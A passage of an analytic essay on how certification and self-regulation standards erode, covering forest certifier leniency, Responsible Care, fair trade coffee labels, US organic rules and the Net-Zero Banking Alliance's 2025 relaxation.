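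Becker and Milbourn found that accounting data predicted defaults no worse when Fitch's share was high, which suggests that Fitch hadn't simply grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict. One of their explanations is that an agency stays accurate mainly to protect its future profits, since its mistakes can take years to come to light. If a rival takes some of those profits, the agency has less reason to be accurate.

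This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Chile. Bae and colleagues (2015) found that the result for inflated ratings depends on how researchers control for differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt, found signs that DBRS, a smaller agency, used relatively lenient ratings to gain market share, but that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for this purpose.

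### Stricter checks when firms can leave

Stricter auditing is less clearly beneficial when participation is voluntary. A forest owner who dislikes a strict auditor can drop the FSC label or switch to a more lenient certifier, since several companies compete to audit forests for the same label. Shoppers see the FSC logo and not the certifier's name, so the distrust that Lerner and Tirole argue lax certifiers face offers little protection here.

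The economist Johanna Isman studied both choices in the thesis *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (2024), using more than 6,000 yearly observations of forests in the Americas and large parts of Asia between 2015 and 2019, and a survey of forest managers about the fees they paid. FSC publishes its audit results, but these don't include the violations an auditor missed, so a short list could mean a lenient certifier or a well-run forest. Isman therefore used a statistical model to adjust for the characteristics of each forest and for the possibility that well-run forests favour particular certifiers.

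According to the model, the most lenient certifier reports about a third of the violations that the strictest would report in the same circumstances. Forest managers would pay over $4,000 extra, about 40% of the average fee, for a certifier that reports one standard deviation fewer violations. They would pay a similar amount to avoid changing certifiers, which limits how much they shop around. Certifiers reported roughly twice as many violations when FSC's accreditation body inspected them.

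Isman then simulated what would happen if FSC demanded more rigour from its most lenient certifiers. Forest managers who kept the label would have to correct more violations, but others would give it up and might manage their land less carefully. Fischer and Lyon's model has the same trade-off between strict criteria and membership. The net effect was positive for increases in minimum rigour of up to about 250%, and negative beyond that. If this is even roughly right, FSC could supervise its certifiers much more strictly before the departures outweighed the benefits.

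FSC cannot set a certifier's rigour directly, but it can suspend a lenient certifier. In another simulation, suspending the most lenient certifier reduced participation by almost 6% but raised quality across certified and uncertified forests by 2.5%. Isman estimates the net gain to society at about $23 million, based partly on surveys of what consumers would pay for certified wood.

These are simulations, so their results depend on how well the model captures the behaviour of owners and certifiers. Isman also measures quality by the number of violations auditors report, since owners must correct those to keep the label, but this doesn't directly measure the condition of the forest. Most of the studies Isman reviews found that certification had no significant effect on tree cover, although it may bring other benefits that are harder to measure.

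### Self-regulation without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For years the programme required no outside auditor. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that the codes emerged in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered unsafe.

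The association's roughly 180 members all had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices. These practices specified actions rather than results. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but set its own target. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a programme to use less office paper could have met this requirement. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was competition law, which restricts how far rival companies can punish each other for breaking a shared agreement.

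Researchers disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Optimists thought executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, and companies would come to share new norms and learn useful methods from each other. Pessimists expected companies to adopt the code on paper and do little. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. A shared badge also makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

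These theories also make different predictions about who joins. A very large company such as DuPont has so much to gain from a better industry reputation that it may join even if others do nothing. But a programme that cannot keep bad companies out may attract heavy polluters that want to hide their record.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members and concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. The comparison was essential because the whole industry was becoming cleaner anyway. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But if heavy polluters were more likely to join, the comparison could make the programme look less effective than it was.

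The American version of Responsible Care was not especially weak. *Voluntary Codes* describes it as arguably stronger than Canada's in some respects, and notes that chemical associations in many other countries did not require members to take part.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the American nuclear power industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, assesses plants itself. It has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute did not need the power to close a plant because it could report the plant to the regulator.

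In 2002, the industry responded to the research by telling the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King also argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on impartial compliance checks.

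These changes addressed the main criticism, but they are not evidence that members later polluted less. Outside verification makes it harder to adopt a code only on paper. But if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, they recreate the conflict of interest in Gujarat. Verifying that a company has a plan to reduce waste also doesn't show that its waste has fallen.

### When the criteria change

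Credit ratings partly blur the distinction between criteria and enforcement, because an agency that gives its top grade more generously changes what the grade means under the same label. In the other studies so far, the written requirements stayed fixed and only the checking varied. Two further studies look at what happened after the requirements became stricter.

*Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, shows how lax enforcement can undo a stricter standard. They examined vehicle inspections after a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the limits changed, which is suspiciously soon for repairs to be the explanation.

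The other study concerns FSC, which tried in 2014 to make certified companies preserve at least 80% of their intact forest landscapes (forest still in its natural state). Isman and co-authors found that Russian logging concessions with intact forest then became less likely to obtain or keep the label than concessions without any. Some evidence suggested that the rule helped conserve intact forest in certified areas, but the researchers found no reduction in tree cover loss there and could not explain the improvement. The departures suggest that members' threats to leave can be real when keeping a label means giving up production. Audit data do not show how standard-setters decide to respond to such threats.

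## Case histories of fair trade and organic labels

In the American markets for fair trade and organic food, campaigners and small farmers set demanding criteria. When large companies became interested, someone had to decide how much to require of them. Several of these decisions are well documented.

### Fair trade coffee and its largest buyers

Under the original fair trade model, an importer buys coffee directly from a cooperative of small farmers and pays at least a fixed minimum price, plus a premium that the cooperative spends on shared projects. According to Bacon's *Who decides what is fair in fair trade?*, a cooperative of indigenous farmers in Mexico and the Dutch organisation Solidaridad created the first fair trade label in 1988 so that ordinary companies could sell fair trade coffee alongside their other products. In 1997 the national labelling bodies of Europe and North America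 formed an international standard-setter, now called Fairtrade International. Its American member, TransFair USA, licensed companies to use the label and charged them a fee per pound of coffee sold.

At first, a company in the United States could use the fair trade label only if it bought at least 5% of its coffee on fair trade terms. TransFair USA had dropped this requirement by 2000, when Starbucks joined while buying less than 1% of its coffee on those terms. *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Jaffee and Howard 2016) traces this history, drawing partly on Jaffee's earlier study of the movement. Small roasters that sold only fair trade coffee complained of free-riding, because Starbucks displayed the same label but paid the higher fair trade price on so little of its coffee.

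This fits the definition of erosion. The 5% minimum had stopped companies from buying a token amount of certified coffee to improve their image, and there is no sign that anyone had found the risk of such purchases smaller than expected. But Starbucks was not yet a member, so it could not threaten to leave. The pressure probably came from the sales TransFair USA would miss if Starbucks stayed out.

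The members that did leave were the strict ones. By 2011 virtually all the small and medium-sized companies that had joined out of commitment to the movement had given up TransFair certification. TransFair USA lost little when they left, because they bought much less coffee than the large buyers. Bacon notes that Starbucks eventually bought more than three times as much fair trade coffee as all the alternative trade organisations in the United States combined. Licence fees provided 70% of TransFair USA's $10 million budget in 2009, according to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A large buyer's threat to leave therefore carries much more weight than a small one's, and here the large buyers wanted looser terms.

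A similar dispute arose in Britain in 2005, when the Fairtrade Foundation, the national labelling body, certified a single coffee blend from Nestlé. Many campaigners were boycotting Nestlé over its marketing of baby milk. The Foundation did not have to relax its criteria, because they covered the certified coffee and not the rest of a company's business. According to Jaffee and Howard, TransFair USA's deals with large companies set precedents for the whole international system.

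Small farmers had little say in these decisions. Almost from the start, TransFair USA gave civil society groups no meaningful part in its governance, and its chief executive held considerable power. Producers had no votes at the international body when it began in 1997. By 2006 they held four of the twelve board seats, but the national labelling bodies held the balance of power.

### A price floor that fell without a vote

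The minimum price was fair trade's main financial protection for farmers. In 1988 it was $1.26 per pound of coffee, including the premium, and in early 2007 it was still $1.26. The only increase in between came indirectly, from a 1995 change in where along the shipping route the price applied, which was worth about 6 cents. Bacon calculates that the price would have needed to reach $2.29 by the end of 2008 to keep up with American inflation. It was actually $1.35, so it had lost 41% of its real value.

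Inflation lowered the real value of the price floor a little each year without anyone having to propose a cut, because the nominal price stayed the same unless the standard-setter agreed to raise it. If the price had risen automatically with the cost of living, anyone who wanted a lower one would have had to win a vote.

In 2006 CLAC, the association of Latin American and Caribbean fair trade cooperatives, asked Bacon to study the cost of sustainable coffee production, so Bacon took part in the dispute as well as writing its history. CLAC used the study to propose a price of $1.36, rising to $1.41 a year later. The international board initially rejected the proposal, saying that its standards committee set prices. Several representatives of the national labelling bodies apparently also feared that an increase would drive away large companies that had recently joined.

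CLAC's president, who sat on the board, argued that the board itself should make such a basic decision. Cooperatives and allied alternative traders lobbied the other board members, and the labelling bodies consulted the companies they licensed. Most of the companies were open to a small increase, although one reportedly called the farmers greedy. In March 2007 the board agreed to $1.31, rising to $1.35 the next year.

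Departures were apparently less likely than some board members had feared. But this was an easy test, because market prices were fairly high and many buyers were already paying more than the minimum. Bacon suspects a larger increase would have met stronger resistance. The standard-setter raised the minimum price again in 2011, to $1.60 including the premium, still well below the $2.29 that would have kept up with inflation by 2008.

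Producers later gained more formal power. In 2013 their share of the votes in the general assembly rose from three out of 22 to half (Fairtrade International, 2013). Amending Fairtrade International's *Constitution of the Association* (2026) requires 75% of all votes, so either the producers or the national organisations can block an amendment by voting together. But the assembly mainly decides on membership, approves the accounts and ratifies board members (Fairtrade International, *How we are governed*). The board is more powerful, and producers held four of its eleven seats in 2014, hardly a larger share than before. Their veto over constitutional amendments therefore does not necessarily protect the price floor.

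### Plantations and the American departure

The movement finally split over who could grow fair trade products. The international body certified plantations with hired workers for tea, bananas and flowers, among other crops. It reserved coffee, cocoa, sugar, honey, cotton and rice for small farmers, and these six crops accounted for 76% of fair trade revenue. In 2011 TransFair USA, by then renamed Fair Trade USA, left the international system and opened every crop to plantations. Organised small producers had no seats in its governance.

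Paul Rice, the chief executive of Fair Trade USA, argued that fair trade was excluding hired farm workers, "the poorest of the poor". His argument has some force, because the poorest people in coffee farming are often migrant labourers, who own no land and so cannot join a cooperative, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Even small fair trade farms in Costa Rica hired migrants for the harvest. Rice acknowledged that the benefits were not reaching them.

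Small farmers objected to opening the label to plantations because there were already too few fair trade buyers. Producer organisations sold only 31% of their harvests on fair trade terms in 2011, and critics expected large companies to move their orders from cooperatives to plantations. Opening the label therefore reduced small farmers' protection against larger competitors but offered plantation workers some protection for the first time. Whether this weakened the standard depends on whom it was meant to protect, and people in the movement disagreed about that.

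Jaffee and Howard judged Fair Trade USA's rules on hired labour to be the least rigorous among the labels they compared, which is not what one would expect if the new criteria were meant to help hired workers. The international body required progress towards a living wage from 2014, and gave workers a majority on the committees that spent the premium, with no vote for managers. Fair Trade USA had no binding requirement on living wages and required only that both workers and managers sit on the committee.

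### Organic food and the 2005 rider

The Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 made the American government the standard-setter for organic food. It required the Department of Agriculture to write national criteria, with advice from a 15-member National Organic Standards Board. Farmers can still choose whether to grow organically, but the law controls who may use the word "organic".

In December 1997 the US Department of Agriculture published a draft rule that did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation and sewage sludge in organic production. It received 275,603 public comments, most of them hostile, and prohibited all three in the final rule in December 2000. The public had stopped the standard from weakening before it took effect. Bacon sees such mass participation as a sign that the organic system is more democratic than those of other labels, but notes that it does not always lead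 to higher standards.

The final rule also barred certifiers from requiring more than the federal criteria for certification. Private organic certifiers had previously applied their own criteria. A single set of criteria made the label easier to understand, and certifiers could no longer attract clients with looser criteria. But it also prevented them from attracting buyers with stricter criteria, so any improvement now had to come from the government.

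Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower in Maine, sued the US Department of Agriculture, arguing that parts of its organic rule were weaker than the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990. In January 2005 a federal appeals court agreed with him on several points. Most importantly, it found that the Act did not allow synthetic ingredients in processed food labelled organic, although the department's rule permitted a list of them.

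Later that year, Congress changed the Act to allow these ingredients by adding a provision to the annual agriculture spending bill. The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, had lobbied for this. Supporters of the change argued that without it, many processed foods would lose the organic label, which would reduce demand for the organic crops in them.

Whether the rider weakened the standard depends on the starting point. The rider eroded the Act as the court had interpreted it, because it removed a protection without new evidence about the ingredients. But companies had been using the ingredients under the department's rule since 2002, so for shoppers the rider mostly preserved existing practice. The procedure is harder to defend, because Congress could pass the rider without inviting public comments, which the department had to do for its draft rule.

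The law bars competing standards from using the word "organic", so companies could not respond to the ruling by moving to a laxer organic label or making the usual threat to leave. But they could still lobby the legislature that controlled the criteria.

### The sunset vote

The 1990 Act generally bans synthetic substances in organic farming but allows exemptions, which the department records on a National List. Each exemption expires after five years unless the board has reviewed it and the agriculture secretary has renewed it. People in the industry call this review the "sunset". Any motion before the board needs two thirds of the votes cast, or ten if all 15 members vote.

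Until 2013, an exemption allowing an otherwise prohibited substance in organic production expired unless two-thirds of the US National Organic Standards Board voted to renew it. In September of that year, the Department of Agriculture changed the process so that an exemption stayed in place unless two-thirds of the board voted to remove it.

Suppose that eight members want to end an exemption and seven want to keep it. Under the old procedure, a motion to renew would get seven votes, three short of the ten it needed, and the exemption would lapse. Under the new procedure, a motion to remove gets eight votes, two short of ten, and the exemption stays. If the split is reversed, so that eight members want to keep the exemption, it would still have lapsed under the old procedure and still stays under the new one. This table covers every possible split:

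| Members who want to end the exemption | Motion to renew (before 2013) | Motion to remove (since 2013) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | Stays | Stays |
| 6 to 9 | Lapses | Stays |
| 10 to 15 | Lapses | Lapses |

The change matters only when the board is divided, and then it always favours the exemption. Six votes were once enough to end an exemption and are now enough to keep one. By law, three board members represent consumers or the public interest and three are experts in environmental protection, so these six could once have ended any exemption by voting together. Farmers, food processors and retailers have seven seats, so they can now keep any exemption if they vote together. In practice, members do not always vote with their group.

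The argument for the new procedure is reasonable. The board needs a two-thirds vote to recommend a new exemption, so in fairness to businesses it should need the same to remove one. Otherwise, a minority could ban an ingredient that farmers and companies had come to depend on. But this argument conflicts with the purpose of an expiry date. Congress made exemptions temporary, which suggests that it wanted their supporters to justify them again every five years. The department also changed the procedure for every substance at once, without new evidence that any of them was safer than the board had believed.

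The change has lasted. In December 2018 Congress amended the Act to require a two-thirds vote on any motion to amend the National List. Because removing a substance amends the list, the new wording supports the 2013 procedure and would make it harder for a later administration to restore the old one. The department can still reject a two-thirds vote for removal. In 2016 the board voted by more than that margin to remove carrageenan, a thickener made from seaweed, but the department kept it on the list in 2018.

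### Did larger markets help farmers?

Defenders of looser fair trade criteria say that large companies brought in sales that small companies never could. American sales of fair trade coffee did rise, from about 76,000 pounds in 1998 to nearly 110 million pounds in 2009, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Worldwide sales of all fair trade products grew from less than $1 billion in 2001 to over $7 billion about a decade later. As with the earlier label that did more good after halving its requirement, smaller commitments can do more good in total than larger ones, especially when one buyer is as big as Starbucks.

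Growth also gave farmers a way into international trade. Bacon reports that small farmers' cooperatives in several countries used fair trade to take over up to 30% of coffee exports from multinational companies and wealthy exporters. Merling Preza, who managed a cooperative of 2,300 members in Nicaragua, said that small producers would never have entered international trade without fair trade.

The evidence on income is weaker. TransFair USA estimated that fair trade coffee sales had earned farmers and their organisations an extra $143 million by 2008. About 700,000 farmers belonged to certified coffee cooperatives worldwide, so an equal split would have given each about $200 over the whole period. Some of them also earned money from sales in Europe, which the estimate probably leaves out.

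The estimate may also be too high, because the usual method compares the fair trade price with the price of standard commodity coffee. A farmer with unusually good beans might have sold them for more than either price. If the beans were worth $1.70 a pound on the open market and the farmer sold them at a fair trade price of $1.40, he or she would lose 30 cents a pound. But if commodity coffee cost $1.20, the calculation would show a gain of 20 cents.

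Certified coffee farmers sold only 20% to 30% of their coffee on fair trade terms. In 2008 the premium was 10 cents a pound, so a cooperative that sold a quarter of its coffee as fair trade earned an average of 2.5 cents a pound across its harvest. When the market price was above the minimum, this premium was the only extra payment the rules guaranteed for conventional coffee. Certifying more farmers spread the benefits more widely but reduced them for each farmer unless sales grew equally fast. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that retailers thought neither the international body nor Fair Trade USA had enough data to show that growers were better off. Rice replied that fair trade was the only certification that proved farmers were getting more money.

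The defenders are therefore right about sales and probably right about access to markets, but their claim about income has weaker support. The evidence does not show how much of the growth depended on looser criteria. Starbucks might have refused to join under a 5% minimum, or it might have accepted a minimum that started low and rose each year. TransFair USA could have tried a rising minimum before dropping the requirement altogether.

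### The breakaway labels

Small farmers and committed companies eventually backed labels of their own. The Swiss organic certifier IMO launched Fair for Life in 2006, and several American companies that were unhappy with TransFair USA adopted it. When Fair Trade USA left the international system, the international body started a replacement called Fairtrade America. CLAC created the Small Producers' Symbol, which reached American shops in 2012. Jaffee and Howard compared the rules of all four labels as they stood in about 2014:

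| | Fair Trade USA | Fairtrade America | Fair for Life | Small Producers' Symbol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small producers' role in governance | None | Half of assembly, 36% of board | None | Own the label |
| Minimum share of a company's purchases | None | None | Yes | 5%, rising to 25% |
| Plantation crops allowed | All | Some, but not coffee or cocoa | All | None |
| Minimum prices | International floor | International floor | Negotiated | Above the international floor |
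| Least certified content in mixed products | 20% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The Small Producers' Symbol restored requirements that the older labels had given up. A company must buy 5% of its total volume on the label's terms by its second year, and the share then rises by five percentage points a year to 25%. The label's code of conduct also excludes companies whose wider behaviour violates its principles. But by 2014 it had only nine licensed companies and 60 producer groups. Fair Trade USA kept most of the largest companies, and Jaffee and Howard concluded that stricter labels tended to be smaller. The breakaway label preserved strict criteria for a small part of the market but did not lead Fair Trade USA to tighten its own.

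Jaffee and Howard argue that fair trade reverses the usual pattern, in which a strict label comes first and laxer rivals undercut it. TransFair USA weakened its criteria while it had a monopoly on fair trade certification, and the later labels were stricter in many respects. However, the comparison covers only labels that make fair trade their main claim. It leaves out the Rainforest Alliance, which also certified coffee but set no minimum price and licensed its label for products with as little as 30% certified content. A roaster that found TransFair USA too demanding could have switched to the Rainforest Alliance label, so TransFair USA may have faced more competition than the word "monopoly" suggests.

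Organic farmers who wanted stricter rules had to build on the federal label. In 2017 the organic board voted 8 to 7 against a ban on hydroponic growing, in which plants grow without soil. Farmers who objected founded the Real Organic Project, which certifies farms that hold the federal organic certificate and meet extra requirements, such as growing crops in soil. Its label gives buyers a stricter option, but federal rules still determine who may call their food organic.

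Like most case histories, these are a poor guide to how often standards weaken, because they were written only where people fought over the criteria. They also miss companies that decided not to apply because of a strict rule and never complained. Even the disputed labels sometimes became stricter. The international fair trade body raised its prices in 2007 and 2011, and in 2014 it strengthened plantation workers' right to organise, with advice from trade unions.

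## Case histories of climate alliances that relaxed their targets

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a group of banks that had promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, meaning that removals from the atmosphere would balance any remaining emissions. Unlike TransFair USA, which relaxed its fair trade criteria to bring large companies in, the alliance relaxed its criteria after its largest members had started to leave. It closed less than six months later. The alliance published its voting rules and each version of its criteria, so outsiders can follow its decline more closely than most.

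### Criteria written by the banks

The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, UNEP FI, brought the Net-Zero Banking Alliance together in April 2021, and UNEP FI's *43 banks launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance* lists the founding members' commitments. Each bank signed a statement committing it to a path consistent with at most 1.5°C of warming (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021). UNEP FI's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2021) gave a bank 18 months to set its first targets for 2030 and 2050, and another 18 months to cover all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors, such as coal, cement and agriculture. The rules were "comply-or-explain", so a bank could miss a mandatory requirement if it gave a reason.

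The guidelines referred only to the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, which are to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. In its answers to common questions, UNEP FI explained that members could not use scenarios that allow up to 2°C of warming, even though some of these count as "Paris aligned", because the statement members had signed specified 1.5°C and recent science had shown how much worse 2°C would be.

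Only banks could vote on the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's criteria, though scientific advisers and civil society groups could comment. Under the alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023), each member had one vote, at least half of the members had to take part, and a change needed two thirds of the votes cast. In principle, a third of the members could therefore rewrite the criteria. A steering group of 12 banks and one UN representative made the proposals and could expel a bank for breaking its commitments.

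Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that had accredited the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, updated its criteria in June 2022. Later that year, the alliance's chair, Tracey McDermott, assured members in a letter that the campaign could not impose requirements on the alliance or on any bank.

Even so, the banks voted to tighten the criteria in March 2024. According to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines* (2024), the vote comfortably cleared both thresholds. The new criteria extended the targets to capital markets work, in which a bank helps clients issue shares and bonds. For some banks, this work was the largest source of the emissions attributed to them. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) gave members until 1 November 2025 to include it.

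A few members thought the criteria were still too weak. Climate Home's *The world's biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis* reports that the Dutch Triodos Bank and the British Ecology Building Society had threatened to leave in late 2023. They stayed, hoping to change the alliance from within. At its largest, by UNEP FI's count, the alliance had 145 members in 44 countries, with 41% of the world's banking assets.

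### The largest members leave

The six largest American banks left the alliance within 32 days. Goldman Sachs left first, on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America followed before the end of the month, and Morgan Stanley in early January. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) reported the last exit, JPMorgan's, on 7 January.

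Four Canadian banks jointly announced their departure on 17 January. All four said they were still committed to meeting climate-related targets, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In *Tracking the Net Zero Banking Alliance*, the campaign group BankTrack, which monitored the alliance throughout its life, counts six departures by Canadian banks and six by Australian and Japanese banks.

By April 2025, the Net Zero Banking Alliance's membership had fallen by about 12% from the year before, but its members' combined assets had fallen by more than a third. ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C* reported 128 banks with $47 trillion in assets, down from $74 trillion.

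### The April 2025 vote

After these departures, *The NZBA's moment of truth* (BankTrack, 2025) argued that the alliance could tighten its criteria because it no longer had to accommodate some of the world's largest lenders to fossil fuel companies. On 15 April, the remaining members relaxed the criteria instead. The alliance's announcement said they had voted "overwhelmingly" for the changes. Its chair told Reuters that over 80% of members had voted and that 90% of the votes were in favour (Furness, 2025, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*).

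The alliance had 129 members that day, according to BankTrack's *‘Net Zero banks’ turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target* (2025). At least 104 banks must therefore have voted. If exactly 104 did, about 94 supported the change and 10 opposed it, and 35 opposing votes would have been enough to block it. The alliance kept each bank's vote secret, so the opponents' names are unknown.

If the motion had failed, the 1.5°C requirement would have stayed and the capital markets deadline would have arrived that November, so the default favoured the strict criteria. The two-thirds rule made no difference. A supermajority rule protects a minority only if it is large enough to block a change, and in this body, made up entirely of banks, the minority was so small that the change would have passed under almost any threshold.

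This table compares the 2024 guidelines with the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025), which replaced them.

| | April 2024 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature goal | 1.5°C at a minimum | Well below 2°C, striving for 1.5°C |
| Targets for 2030 and 2050 | Mandatory, or explain | Recommended |
| First targets within 18 months | Mandatory, or explain | Encouraged |
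| Date of the intermediate target | 2030 or sooner | 2030 or five years ahead, whichever is later |
| Capital markets work | In all targets by November 2025 | Recommended, with no deadline |
| Annual progress report | Mandatory, or explain | Recommended |
| Independent check of that report | Encouraged | Recommended |

Almost every "shall" became a "should". One exception was the rule that banks must set their targets "independently and individually", which protects them against accusations of collusion. The advice on independent checks became slightly firmer but remained optional.

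In *NZBA loosens climate ambitions*, economists at ABN AMRO, a member bank, gave reasons for calling this adaptation. Warming had reached 1.39°C by March 2025 and was on course to pass 1.5°C in 2029. A bank that kept its lending on a 1.5°C path while governments retreated from their own climate policies might have to shrink quickly. They also reported a member bank's view that the 1.5°C limit had kept out banks from China and India. They still concluded that the alliance had lowered its ambitions. They thought members would probably switch to a 1.7°C path, which allows almost two and a half times as much carbon dioxide.

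Most of the change was erosion. The evidence about warming showed that the 1.5°C target had become harder to meet, but not that the world needed less protection, and the new guidance repeated the scientific consensus that warming must stay within 1.5°C to avoid the worst effects. The evidence also does not explain why a bank that missed a target should no longer have to give a reason. The alliance's announcement, reproduced in Ethical Marketing News' *Net-Zero Banking Alliance renews mandate with increased focus on unlocking opportunities*, said that many members now faced new climate reporting laws. That is a fair argument for dropping duplicate paperwork, but the guidance was also meant for banks in countries without such laws.

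### Whether the looser criteria kept members

Triodos Bank was the first bank to leave after the vote, announcing its exit the same day because it objected to the lower ambition and less strict requirements (Triodos Bank, 2025). The three large Dutch members, Rabobank, ABN AMRO and ING, stayed.

No other major bank left for about 12 weeks after the vote. Then HSBC, a founding member, left on 11 July, Barclays followed on 1 August, and UBS also left that summer. On 27 August the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025) paused its activities and asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with published guidance. They agreed, and it ceased operations on 3 October (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). The alliance did not announce a tally this time. Any bank can still use its guidance.

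The looser criteria kept the large European banks for three to four months at most, and may have had no effect, since nobody knows how many banks would have left in April if the motion had failed. BankTrack believes members loosened the requirements to stop the exodus, and if so, they failed. The chair also hoped the change would attract new members, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*, but the alliance closed too soon to tell much about whether it would.

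The reasons banks gave for leaving suggest why looser criteria did not help. Barclays said that after so many departures, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition", as quoted in Finextra's *Barclays follows HSBC out of the Net Zero Banking Alliance*. Relaxing the criteria could not solve that problem because it could not bring the American banks back. HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* credited the alliance with helping banks establish their first approach to setting targets. Brian O'Hanlon of RMI, a think tank that worked with the alliance, had made a similar point to Climate Home months earlier. He said most banks had joined mainly to agree on a common method, and some that had since built up their own expertise now saw more risk than benefit in membership.

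### Political pressure and commercial competition

Most accounts attribute the American banks' departures mainly to politics. None of the banks gave an official reason, so this is an inference, but the evidence for it is strong.

A 2021 Texas law bars state and local governments from contracting with companies that "boycott" the fossil fuel industry. In 2023 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began reviewing banks that belonged to the alliance, putting at risk their business selling bonds for Texas cities and schools. Wells Fargo left in December 2024, and Texas cleared it on 20 December, according to The Bond Buyer's *JP Morgan joins exodus from climate group*. After the other large banks also left, Paxton closed the reviews of Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan. His office's announcement, *Following Attorney General Ken Paxton's Urging, All US-Based Major Banks Withdraw*,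 warned that membership could bar a bank from contracts with Texas public bodies.

Texas acted as a gatekeeper, but unlike the federal agency that required LEED, it penalised firms for taking part in a voluntary scheme. The penalties depended on whether a bank was a member, so they still applied to members with a 2°C target.

Competition law added to the pressure. In 2022, attorneys general from 19 Republican-led states began investigating whether banks were using the alliance to collude in denying credit to fossil fuel companies. In December 2024, a Republican-led committee of the House of Representatives said it had found "substantial evidence of collusion" in the financial industry's climate work. The alliance had anticipated this danger. It had originally told banks to set targets, and in its 2024 guidelines it added that they should do so "individually and independently".

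The alternative explanation is commercial. In *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat* (2025), carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Triodos Bank's chief economist argued that banks abandon their promises as soon as those promises threaten short-term profits. Some of the timing fits this explanation. The capital markets rule was due to take effect in November 2025, and it would have mattered a great deal to Wall Street, which earns much of its income from issuing shares and bonds. Two months before leaving the alliance, Morgan Stanley announced that it would base its targets on a range of 1.5°C to 1.7°C, which was looser than the alliance allowed.

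Banks do not seem to have lost much business by joining the alliance. Climate Home describes a European Central Bank study that found virtually no difference in lending between European banks inside and outside it. Members had not withdrawn from polluting companies any more than other banks had, or pressed them harder to cut emissions. If members were lending to the same companies as other banks, they were not losing those customers to laxer rivals. The study did not cover American banks or the capital markets rule, which had yet to take effect. Still, the banks that left kept their own net-zero targets at first, as one would expect if they wanted to get off the membership list rather than abandon the targets.

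The study also implies that relaxing the alliance's criteria may have done little harm to the climate. The alliance had changed what banks published. None had a sectoral 2030 target based on a 1.5°C scenario when it began, and over 100 had set such targets by 2025. There is much less evidence that it changed what they financed.

Commercial competition probably mattered more as the departures spread. Barclays said it left because other lenders had, which fits a stag hunt. The earlier American exits are harder to explain this way. The six banks left within weeks of each other, but they were also under pressure from the same politicians, so each might have left regardless of what the others did.

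### The asset managers' version

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a sister alliance for investment firms, also relaxed its targets. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its operations that month to review its rules. In October it stopped asking members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). The initiative said the change reflected "jurisdictional realities" and made room for firms from more markets. Unlike the banks' alliance, it suspended its work before relaxing its criteria, and it survived the change.

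### The Science Based Targets initiative

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks whether companies' climate targets are strict enough. It is a UK charity with a subsidiary that validates the targets, according to SBTi's *Financial Institutions Net-Zero Standard Target-Setting Methods and Tool Documentation* (2025). Companies do not vote on SBTi's criteria, but they pay for validation, which gives SBTi a financial reason to keep them happy.

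On 9 April 2024, the board of trustees of the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) announced that companies would be able to use certificates, including carbon credits, to meet targets for emissions in their supply chains. A carbon credit represents a tonne of emissions that someone else has avoided or removed, for instance by protecting a forest. Until then, SBTi had refused to count credits as reductions in a company's own emissions. Supply-chain emissions are the largest part of most companies' footprints and the hardest to cut, so the exception would have been large.

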